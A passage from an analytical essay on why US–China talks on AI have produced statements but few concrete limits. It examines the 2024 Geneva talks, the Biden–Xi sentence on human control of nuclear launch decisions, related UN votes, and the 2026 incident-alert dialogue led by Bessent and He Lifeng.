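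Defenders of the view reply that trade deals have organized beneficiaries. Soybean farmers know who buys their crop and can tell their senators when the orders stop. Putnam argues that the people whose interests are most affected have special influence over whether a country accepts a deal. By contrast, the main benefit of a limit on AI, a lower risk of disaster, would be spread over everyone, while the burden would fall on a few companies and the armed forces.

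This is a good reply, but it is weaker now that Amodei and Altman have gone to the Security Council. Two of the most important American AI companies want shared rules, and they are organized. Their support didn't persuade Trump, so a lobby may help a limit but isn't enough when the president disagrees.

Trump's position also raises a more basic problem. In Putnam's simplest model, negotiators have no preferences of their own and only want a deal their supporters will accept. But Trump said he didn't want guardrails himself, not that Congress would reject them. He may have been calculating what would please supporters, or he may have sincerely believed that limits would make the United States lose its lead. If the belief was sincere, the obstacle would be closer to the conflict of interest over who leads than to domestic politics.

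Even a leader who did blame domestic opponents might be bluffing, because a negotiator constrained at home can often get better terms. In talks over the Panama Canal, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a warning reflects a real constraint or is a bargaining tactic.

### Whether public concern has changed the incentives

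The hacking of Hugging Face and the letters from Congress suggest that AI safety had become a more rewarding subject for American politicians by autumn 2026. On Putnam's account, that could make a deal easier to reach, because people accept fewer deals when they would lose little without one. An accident that makes inaction look dangerous should therefore enlarge the win-set.

Publicity can shrink the range of deals that could win approval at home by drawing in people who worry less about having no deal, as Putnam thinks happened with the Panama Canal. In November 2026, American attention turned to a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China, an allegation Beijing called groundless. Senior lawmakers from both parties soon demanded tighter chip controls, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Two senior House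 Republicans also urged Trump to back cheap American models against Chinese ones, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reported.

A senator can want both a pause in AI development and a ban on chip sales without contradiction. But together these demands would leave American negotiators asking Beijing for a large concession with very little to offer in return. Letters from politicians are only indirect evidence of what voters want, and worried voters might be satisfied with a hotline. Public concern has probably made safety announcements more politically useful in Washington. There is much less evidence that it has made limits politically easier to agree to, and none that it has changed what Chinese domestic actors would accept.

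### When domestic politics would allow a limit

Putnam's main example is the successful 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany promised extra government spending and President Jimmy Carter promised to end controls on American oil prices. Both governments kept their promises. Within each government, a powerful minority wanted the promised policy for domestic reasons, and foreign pressure helped that minority win. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favored the spending but pretended to be reluctant.

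If domestic incentives are the main obstacle, Washington and Beijing will keep agreeing on statements and channels until each government has a strong group in favor of a limit. Better inspection tools alone would not be enough, nor would a change of opinion in only one country. The Democratic senators, Anthropic and OpenAI could be the beginnings of such a group in the United States, but nobody outside Beijing can say whether China has one.

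Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be a useful test, because hardly any organized group in either country would lose from it. If the two governments can't agree even on that, domestic opposition is unlikely to be the reason.

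## What the Geneva talks of May 2024 show

Geneva was the first meeting between the two governments devoted to AI, so it is the natural place to start testing the five explanations. It is an awkward test, because American officials told reporters beforehand that they wanted neither a joint statement nor any other "deliverables", so the lack of them doesn't show that the talks failed.

### Plans for a modest meeting

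Biden and Xi had promised the talks at Woodside six months earlier. At that summit, Xi and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In April 2024 an article in The Diplomat (2024) suggested that the two governments start with an easier task, sharing their standards and procedures for testing AI. The article judged this politically achievable because the standards and procedures mostly concern civilian systems.

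American officials had modest plans for the Geneva talks. They told reporters that the two sides would exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI, explain their domestic rules and principles, and compare their ideas about international governance (Breaking Defense, *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'*, 2024). Han (2024) reported that they would also discuss how each country defines "risk" and "safety". When asked whether the talks would deal with AI in nuclear forces, an official said only that they would cover the full range of risks.

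The officials were more precise about what they would not do. They ruled out cooperation on frontier research and said that American technology protection policies, including the export controls, were "not up for negotiation". CNBC Africa's *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* reports that one official also said China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. The talks would let American officials raise this concern directly with their Chinese counterparts.

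### Who came

The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology on the White House's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. The Commerce Department, which administers the export controls, also sent officials.

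Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the other side. According to Watson (2024), in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, the Chinese delegation came from six bodies:

- the Foreign Ministry;
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office;
- the Ministry of Science and Technology;
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy;
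- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet;
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

Neither government named its defense ministry among the participants. MacCarthy and Schonander, and also Tech Policy Press, later described the meeting as focused on military uses of AI, but that description is hard to reconcile with the participant lists or the announced agenda. Nuclear weapons did come up, and the Japan Times reported that officials on both sides stressed a shared desire to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

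### What each government published the next day

The White House issued its readout through a spokesperson, Watson, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry posted its own on the social media account of one of its departments. The table compares the White House text with Geopolitechs's translation of the Chinese one.

| Subject | Washington's readout | Beijing's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
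| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | Beneficial, safe and fair |
| What AI is for | Sustainable development in richer and poorer countries | Economic and social development |
| Who should set the rules | A "global consensus", with no forum named | The United Nations, in the leading role |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" |
| What both sides concluded | Nothing reported | AI brings opportunities and risks, and both governments will carry out what their presidents agreed |
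| What should happen next | Keep lines of communication open | Strengthen communication with other countries, including the United States |

The two readouts are closest on what AI should be, and their lists of adjectives could easily be combined. They differ more on who should set the rules, where Beijing repeated its usual preference for the UN.

Washington objected to how China uses AI, and Beijing objected to US restrictions on what China can buy. Washington justifies those restrictions partly by the misuse, so Beijing was objecting to Washington's response to the problem Washington had raised. Keaten and Chan noted that Watson did not specify the misuse. The strength of the Chinese complaint also varies with the translation. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), published on the Chinese government's English website, uses "repression" instead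 of "pressure".

Only Beijing reported a shared conclusion, which was merely that AI presents both opportunities and risks. Washington is unlikely to have disputed this, but it chose not to report any agreement. Neither readout mentioned nuclear weapons or a date for another meeting.

### Whether the talks failed

The talks arguably did what Washington had said they would do. An official had called it "worth opening a channel for communication", and the two governments talked for seven hours. Harjani, in the RSIS commentary, thought that the meeting itself set a useful precedent at a tense time. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, also defends the meeting. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he concedes that it had no significant results but says that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

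The Americans may have set low aims for Geneva because they expected deadlock. Talks that leave out an issue can't be called a failed negotiation over it, but the two sides may have left it out because they knew they would never agree. Beijing wanted relief from the technology restrictions and, according to China-US Focus, proposed joint research projects on AI. American officials had ruled out both before the delegations met, so they had good reason not to promise results.

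This reply better explains the lack of a deal on chips or research than the lack of a joint statement. Both governments had already backed the Bletchley declaration and the American-drafted UN resolution, and an official told reporters that the Americans had "negotiated very hard" with China over the resolution's text. So the delegations could have repeated a sentence from either document. Washington had decided it didn't want a joint statement, perhaps because this was a first meeting between mid-level officials, or because it wanted to keep these talks distinct from its much closer work with allies.

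Nobody seems to have proposed a limit at the Geneva talks, so they are weak evidence about why negotiations over limits break down. They are more useful as evidence about why the two governments didn't start negotiating limits.

### What people said later about the meeting

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation treated their worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Those high hopes don't fit well with the cautious briefing before the talks. The Americans may have hoped for a serious discussion without expecting an agreement, or later accounts may have overstated their hopes.

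Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, gives much the same account. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that American experts outlined the greatest shared risks and Chinese diplomats complained about chips. Singer (2026) is more even-handed, writing in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI".

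Ryan Hass, a former American official now at Brookings, blames poor preparation. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), a published conversation with a colleague, he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda or on what they hoped to achieve. China-US Focus, however, reported months of preparation. Both accounts could be right if officials spent those months settling the date, the place and who would attend.

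These accounts agree on the main point, and Beijing's readout confirms that its officials complained about the restrictions. But every named witness or critic here is American, and McGuire uses the episode to argue for tighter export controls. Nobody has said how much of the seven hours the two sides spent on chips. The Japan Times report, published nine days after the meeting, was more positive about the talks than the later recollections.

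### The second round that never came

American officials still wanted to continue the talks. In June 2024, Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said the two governments could exchange information on how they align advanced AI systems with human values, China-US Focus reported.

Sullivan and Wang met near Beijing on August 27 and 28 and agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese text in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. It is unclear which of them proposed it. Asia News Network's report on the meeting, *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*, attributes the announcement of a second round to Beijing. The announcement fits poorly with the idea that the Chinese government had no further use for the talks.

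Timing was probably a large part of the problem. The two governments took 181 days to get from Woodside to Geneva. At that pace, a round agreed on August 28 would have taken place in late February 2025, five weeks after Biden left office, while a round agreed in Geneva could have taken place in November 2024.

The two sides also disagreed about how urgent the matter was. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang believed in cooperation "at a conceptual level" but saw it as a long process. The phrase "an appropriate time" is consistent with that view. After Trump's election, Sullivan urged the incoming team to take up the dialogue, but found it not particularly interested.

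### What the make-up of the delegations explains

Many American critics blame the poor conversation on whom China sent. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that sending diplomats instead of engineers and scientists greatly limited the substance of the talks. That choice would support the version of the style view that stresses bureaucratic routine, because Yang's department managed the US–China relationship, and export controls were the biggest grievance in it.

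The description of the talks as American engineers facing Chinese diplomats is too simple, although the evidence against it has limits. Only two of the six Chinese bodies deal mainly with foreign policy, while the other four deal with science, the economy, the internet and industry. One of the two American leaders came from the State Department. However, these lists show institutions rather than people, and a science ministry can send someone who knows little science. Yang may also have done most of the talking.

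Beijing's aims may also have shaped its choice of delegation. Singer says that the Chinese officials were "motivated to lift export controls". If that was their purpose, it made sense to send a diplomat who handles the United States. The delegation's make-up would then be evidence of China's interests as much as its habits.

An unofficial meeting in Thailand at about the same time offers a rough comparison. DefenseScoop described it as well planned and more probing than the Geneva talks, which suggests the right people and better preparation can improve discussion. But the participants in Thailand belonged to a continuing series of talks and could not commit their governments to anything, so the comparison can't show that different officials would have reached a deal in Geneva.

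The talks only partly fit another prediction of the style view, that the Americans would bring small, specific proposals and the Chinese would bring general principles. Beijing's readout contains many principles, but the Americans had also planned to explain theirs. They did not have even a small measure to propose, such as the exchange of testing procedures suggested in The Diplomat. The most specific requests on record, for looser controls and joint research, came from the Chinese.

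### How the other explanations fare

The argument over export controls is the best-documented part of the meeting, but it fits nearly every explanation for the lack of concrete measures. Beijing might have objected to the controls because it puts principles first and wanted Washington to stop treating it as an adversary before discussing anything else. It might also have distrusted Washington and seen safety talks as another way to hold China back, or it might have needed more chips. Chinese officials who wanted to impress their superiors would have complained for the record regardless of what they expected in return.

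The participants' accounts give good evidence of distrust. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". But distrust does little to explain the missing joint statement, because a general sentence about safety would have carried almost no risk. The state of the relationship doesn't fully explain it either. According to Radio Free Asia, the other promises from Woodside were progressing, with renewed contacts between the two militaries and talks on fentanyl.

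Unequal capabilities best explain the quarrel over chips. China, which had fewer chips, asked for looser controls, and the United States refused to discuss them. Singer says that a trade of "chips for safety" was rejected in 2024, although it isn't clear that anyone formally offered it in Geneva. Unequal capabilities don't explain the lack of progress on an emergency line as well, since neither side would have had to give up chips for it. Xi had seemed to favor such a line, yet neither government announced a plan for one after Geneva.

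The Geneva talks offer almost no evidence that the difficulty of checking compliance is what prevents concrete measures. Sullivan and McGuire both think that an AI agreement would be hard or impossible to verify, but neither describes this as an obstacle in Geneva. The delegations still had to discuss what each country meant by "risk" and were far from discussing inspectors.

The view that leaders prefer statements to limits fits China fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the Americans turned down a joint statement too. Before the talks, a Carnegie researcher expected Beijing to use them to improve its reputation as a responsible power, according to *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (Capelouto, 2024). China's readout, which praised the UN and announced shared conclusions, served that purpose. The US presidential election was six months away, and a joint text from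 mid-level officials would have brought Biden little credit and given opponents something to attack. If that was the American calculation, domestic politics can discourage even a joint statement.

The usual five explanations leave out a simpler one, that the two governments may not have been equally worried about the same danger. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials sincerely saw the loss of control over advanced AI as an abstract risk, since their own policy concentrated on using AI in the economy. A government that thinks a danger is theoretical has little reason to accept a limit, or even to hurry to set up a telephone line. Singer argues that this view had changed by 2026, partly because a Shanghai laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks.

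Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were ever as unconcerned as they appeared. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and says China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal. If Remler is right, the Chinese may have feigned indifference in Geneva to get concessions on chips from Washington in exchange for safety talks.

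## What the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons shows

Six months after their officials met in Geneva without producing such a statement, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The affirmation belongs with the parallel statements because it names no system or action, and each government published it in its own text. Taken literally, though, it does restrict what a government may do with its most dangerous weapons.

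### From an American promise to a shared sentence

The United States had already made such a promise on its own in October 2022. In the Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In early May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, a State Department official urged China to match that commitment, as RSIS noted at the time. China did not do so at the talks.

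China preferred a treaty in which the five recognized nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The United States has never accepted such a treaty because it wants to be able to respond with nuclear weapons to a very large non-nuclear attack on itself or its allies.

Arms control officials from the two countries had met in Washington on November 6, 2023, for the first time in nearly five years. The meeting produced no specific result and no date for another, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. In July 2024 China suspended discussions about a second round and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department complained that China was following Russia in refusing to separate arms control from other disputes with the United States.

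The suspension closed only one channel. Sullivan and Wang still met near Beijing that August, and the Lima sentence was settled before the presidents met, though how is mostly unknown. At a briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a statement from a conference in Seoul that, in the reporter's words, "said no AI use in nuclear launches". The reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its mind, and why. Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, answered that only the Chinese could explain their decision. Pressed on whether their position had changed, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

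The wording suggests that the Americans also changed their position. Their 2022 promise covered the information a president receives before deciding and the steps that carry out the order, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. Nobody has said publicly whether Beijing asked for the narrower version or the Americans offered it to get a quick result.

### Three texts from one meeting

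Beijing published two accounts of the meeting a few hours apart, and the longer one is closer to Washington's account than to Beijing's shorter one. The table compares both with the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Beijing's official readout is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), and the longer account, from a spokesperson, is the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

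| Subject | White House | Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use them | "stressed the need to maintain human control" over the same decision | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the same decision |
| AI in the armed forces | Develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing | Adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
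| Risks of AI in general | "address the risks of AI systems" | Nothing | "deal with risks of AI systems" |

The spokesperson's version follows the American one almost clause by clause and appears under the heading of common understandings, so the two sides had probably agreed on a draft. If so, the earlier Chinese readout shortened that draft, keeping the nuclear sentence and dropping the one about AI in the armed forces, which might have raised more questions in China. Outsiders who read only that readout could easily have concluded that the presidents disagreed about military AI.

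All three texts say the leaders affirmed or stressed a "need", but none says either government will do anything. The nuclear sentence doesn't mention AI, although the sentences next to it do.

### What the sentence allows

Neither government has said which systems the Lima sentence covers, whether AI may warn or advise, or how much a person has to do to be in control. The table applies the plain words of that sentence and of the 2022 American promise to a few hypothetical arrangements, to show how much depends on the answers.

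| Arrangement | Lima sentence | American promise of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects an attack and launches missiles by itself | Rules it out | Rules it out |
| Software alone judges whether an attack has begun, and the president decides what to do | Allows it | Rules it out, because nobody has checked the information behind the decision |
| Software recommends a response, officers check it and the president decides | Allows it | Allows it |
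| In peacetime, a president orders missiles to fire automatically if an attack destroys the capital | Unclear, because a human decided, but months earlier | Rules it out, because no human takes part in carrying out the order |

The last arrangement has a partial precedent. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders, though it reportedly left the final step to officers in a bunker.

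The arrangements in the middle matter more today. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball recounted that the commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to interpret vast streams of data. This means that AI already processes the information human commanders use to form their views, though it doesn't mean that software is judging attacks alone.

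Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argued that the gravest dangers may come from AI speeding up decisions and shaping "what commanders believe to be true", rather than from giving AI authority over the weapons. The president in Lin's example, who knows only what software has reported, would still satisfy the Lima sentence.

### An important first step or a free one

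Sullivan defended the sentence by telling the reporters, "You need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there." The long-term danger, he said, was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would prove unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He also distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where they are, from nuclear risk reduction, which means avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. On this account, the sentence was a small piece of risk reduction that further measures could build on.

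The best argument against giving the statement much weight also comes from Sullivan, who said there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. If neither government meant to automate the decision to use them, promising not to do so changed nothing about their plans. By Kydd's reasoning about costly signals, the promise also revealed very little about either government's intentions.

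If agreeing to the sentence required no concession from China, it is unclear why China did not agree in May. Beijing may have saved the sentence for a summit, where it would earn more goodwill. It may have disliked being told to "match" an American policy. Or the promise may have had a small military drawback. Because China has far fewer warheads than the United States, it has more reason to worry that a surprise attack would kill its leaders and destroy its missiles before anyone could respond. A system that retaliates automatically is one possible answer, so ruling it out would matter slightly more to China. All three explanations are guesses, but none implies a large concession, and China probably made a small one rather than none.

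A cheap first step can still be a good one, so the better test of Sullivan's case is whether anyone built on it.

### What the two governments did next

Biden and Xi had little time to build anything together, because Biden had 65 days left in office. Sullivan replied "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether there were any assurances that Trump would carry out the agreement.

Congress did write a related policy into the annual defense act, which Biden signed in December 2024. Under the act, it is US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human action. But Congress had been working on the act for most of the year, so it is weak evidence that the Lima statement changed anything. The act's wording also concerns carrying out an order, which the Lima sentence leaves out.

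There is less evidence of progress on definitions. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet on the subject, the major nuclear powers still had no common definitions in July 2026. That September, Shanahan called Lima "an important starting point" and hoped that the upcoming Trump–Xi summit would "begin the harder work" of turning the principle into concrete measures. The two governments' announcements from that summit included nothing about nuclear command. In November, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still called for agreements to turn the "broad political principle" into operational safeguards. Bessent's report from Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions extended the principle to conventional operations but did not define human control over nuclear ones.

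The United Nations gave both governments an easy chance to reaffirm the Lima sentence, and neither took it. On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which quotes the sentence in its preamble and urges other countries to make similar declarations. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. China abstained. The United States voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea and three countries without nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations.

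The resolution quoted the promise the United States had made in Lima but went well beyond it. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight over all of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in it, and not just over the decision to fire. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI might bring to these systems. China abstained for similar reasons. The American vote against the resolution is therefore consistent with the Lima sentence. It also shows that Washington reads that sentence as reserving the decision to fire for humans while allowing AI in the rest of the system.

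In a more modest part of the resolution, the Assembly urged nuclear powers that had not yet published policies on human control to do so, and to say voluntarily, as far as national security allowed, how they put them into practice. The United States had already published such a policy in 2022, and China could have started by turning the Lima sentence into one. These requests would have been a natural next step from Lima, but neither government found them attractive enough to vote for the resolution.

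American attitudes to the UN had also hardened since Lima. The United States voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it voted against a similar one in committee in November 2025, warning of a "global governance regime" that would centralize control over the technology. An administration that objects to UN rules on AI in general might vote against a resolution on nuclear command even if it fully agreed with the Lima sentence.

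The votes are therefore better evidence about nuclear powers than about the US–China relationship. No nuclear-armed country voted for the December resolution. At a UN conference a year later, on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

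Two years later, the skeptics have the stronger argument. Sullivan's case relied partly on a prediction that the two governments would build on the statement, and there is almost no public sign that they have. This test is slightly unfair because the presidency changed hands, and the Biden administration might have worked harder to follow up on a statement it had negotiated. But Trump's officials had an opportunity to return to it when they revived the wider AI talks in 2026.

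### How the five explanations fare

Sullivan advised beginning with basic principles and building from there, an approach observers usually attribute to Chinese diplomats. The American side's conduct at Lima therefore fits poorly with the idea that Americans prefer specifics and Chinese prefer principles. The Americans may, however, have learned what their counterparts would accept and phrased the proposal to suit them.

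The same meeting offers a rough test of whether agreeing on principles leads to specifics. According to the Chinese readout, the presidents reiterated seven "guiding principles" for the relationship, including mutual respect and peaceful coexistence, and the White House text lists most of the same ideas. If Beijing had only been waiting for principles before it discussed details, talks about the meaning of "human control" could have started soon afterwards. Beijing may not have considered the principles settled. Xi listed four "red lines", among them Taiwan and China's right to development, and called them the most important "guardrails" in the relationship. American officials use "guardrails" to mean something very different.

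The presidents agreed on the sentence despite open distrust, as the assurance game predicts for a general statement. Xi warned Biden against saying one thing and doing another, said that containing China was "bound to fail" and again attacked the export controls. Distrust explains the missing definitions less well, because two governments that suspected each other of planning something dangerous would have good reason to ask exactly what the other thought it had promised.

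Unequal capabilities can easily explain the Biden–Xi sentence, because it doesn't require either country to give up any warheads or chips. They might also explain why Washington resists anything broader, since the country with the best AI would lose the most from a ban on using it in warning and planning. However, Britain and France made the same objection at the UN, and neither leads the world in AI. Nuclear powers may simply dislike rules about how their command systems work, whatever their rank in AI.

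The two governments made this promise even though it is practically impossible to check, which is some support for the view that governments prefer statements with nothing in them to verify. But agreeing on definitions wouldn't require inspectors either. Without showing anyone their code, the two sides could publish a list of tasks that software must never do alone. Difficulty of verification can't explain why they haven't, unless they think a clear promise they can't check is worse than a vague one. A vague promise does have an advantage for a government that is still working out how to use AI, because nobody can accuse it of a violation.

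Domestic incentives explain Washington's agreement to the nuclear sentence better than Beijing's. Biden needed no Senate vote for it, and no American general was asking to let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. The White House also needed something new to announce, since its readout largely repeated the one from Woodside a year earlier. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* identified the nuclear sentence as the notable development, and Sullivan mentioned it near the start of the briefing. The Chinese readout put it near the end, after long passages on Taiwan, trade and Ukraine, which suggests that Xi did not want it mainly to impress the Chinese public.

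Both governments could keep the statement on nuclear weapons without doing anything, which set it apart from other proposals. An emergency line needs staff who will answer, an exchange of testing methods needs experts and documents, and a limit on models would need companies to change their plans. The statement also addressed a danger that the Chinese had taken seriously at Geneva, unlike runaway AI.

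### Why it came after the consultations had stopped

China broke off arms control consultations in July but agreed to a sentence about nuclear weapons in November, even though the dispute over Taiwan had not eased. In late October, three weeks before the Lima meeting, Washington had approved another arms package for Taiwan, worth about $2 billion.

The two decisions are easier to reconcile given what each required of Beijing. In the 2023 consultations, American officials had pressed China to be more open about its nuclear forces, and a second round would have brought more such questions. By suspending it, Beijing could punish Washington over Taiwan by withholding something the Americans wanted more than the Chinese did. The Lima sentence required no disclosure, and it came from the presidents and their closest advisers, whose contacts Beijing had kept open, while arms control officials handled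 the suspended talks.

Timing may also have mattered. Xi said in Lima that China was ready to work with the next administration, and a modest success with Biden could show that cooperation was still possible. The meeting might also have been China's last chance to get any credit for the concession, since nobody knew whether Trump would want it.

The suspension may even have made the sentence easier for Beijing to accept. With no arms control meetings scheduled, American officials had no regular opportunity to ask which systems the sentence covered, or whether a computer that advised a president counted as being under human control.

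## Whether a change of negotiators changed the result

In 2026 both governments gave the AI talks to different people. At Geneva in 2024, technology officials from the White House and the State Department had met the head of a Chinese Foreign Ministry department. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent led for Washington, and Beijing put AI under the economic and trade consultations run by Vice Premier He Lifeng. If negotiating habits had kept the earlier talks from producing concrete measures, such a thorough change should have helped. The results did improve slightly, since the two governments now plan a channel for AI incidents. But a lot else had changed too, and the officials' own meetings ended much as they had before.

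### From Beijing in May to New York in September

The two governments talked little about AI safety in 2025. China's account of Trump and Xi's meeting in South Korea that October mentioned AI only in a list of possible areas of cooperation. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the presidents agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow. Biden and Xi had agreed to roughly the same thing at Woodside in 2023.

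Bessent was no less competitive about AI than the officials who had gone to Geneva. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, less than two weeks before meeting He in New York, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

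He nevertheless arrived in New York with a specific proposal. On Sunday, September 20, he suggested a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

On September 24 a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations, which were then in their eighth round. The spokesperson said the two sides had reached several points of consensus on the economy, but mentioned AI in only one sentence and reported no result on it.

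The Foreign Ministry, which had led at Geneva, no longer seemed to be in charge. On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking the "competent department" but did not name it, Wallstreetcn reported.

### Two names for one dialogue

The incident channel went from an American proposal to a presidential announcement in less than a week. The White House published its version late on September 25, and Beijing published a closely matching one the next day. The two texts gave the dialogue different names, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence", according to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026).

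Beijing has not adopted the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen summit in November uses it once, in its summary of what Trump said, and uses "artificial intelligence" for what Xi said. The difference probably matters little in practice for now, because Trump has said he wants the US government to use the new name for AI in all its documents. It would cause problems if American officials later used "super intelligence" only for the most advanced systems, because China could then classify an accident with an older model as an incident when the US did not.

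The language on "misuse" changed slightly more. At Geneva, Washington accused China of misusing AI. In September 2026, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese readout described in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026). The two governments can now use the word without accusing each other, though they may still have different offenders in mind.

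### Bessent's speech and the November round

On November 10 Bessent spoke in New York at the sixtieth-anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, which promotes ties between the two countries. He said the United States aimed to "de-risk, not to decouple", as Newsroom America reported in *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also gave the fullest official account so far of the AI dialogue's purpose. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that, besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

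These were American expectations, and EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject. Bessent also warned that "our interests will not always coincide", and the plan he outlined included no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

A Chinese commentary from early October was more specific than Bessent, so the familiar contrast between American specifics and Chinese generalities does not fully hold here. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US–China AI talks in November will discuss") that the two sides should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. It cited someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said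 time had been very short in September and the two countries had left specific questions for November.

The commentary isn't official policy, and it proposed defining "major risk" first, which a Chinese negotiator could turn into a long discussion of principles. Still, someone close to the Chinese government had evidently thought about how the channel would work and was willing to publish their ideas.

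It is unclear whether the November round took place. On November 17, EconoTimes noted that neither government had announced a date. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit had ended, the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the round as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have publicly reported that it happened.

The round may have been delayed, or officials may have met quietly. They may also count the Shenzhen summit as the round, since He attended the presidents' meeting and Bessent had traveled there with Trump. In the two September texts, the sides promised only an "exchange" of views on risks and benefits, so a conversation on the sidelines of a summit could fulfill that promise. But it would be a poor substitute for a working session on the questions the Chinese side had reportedly put off.

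### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes three versions from that one interview:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

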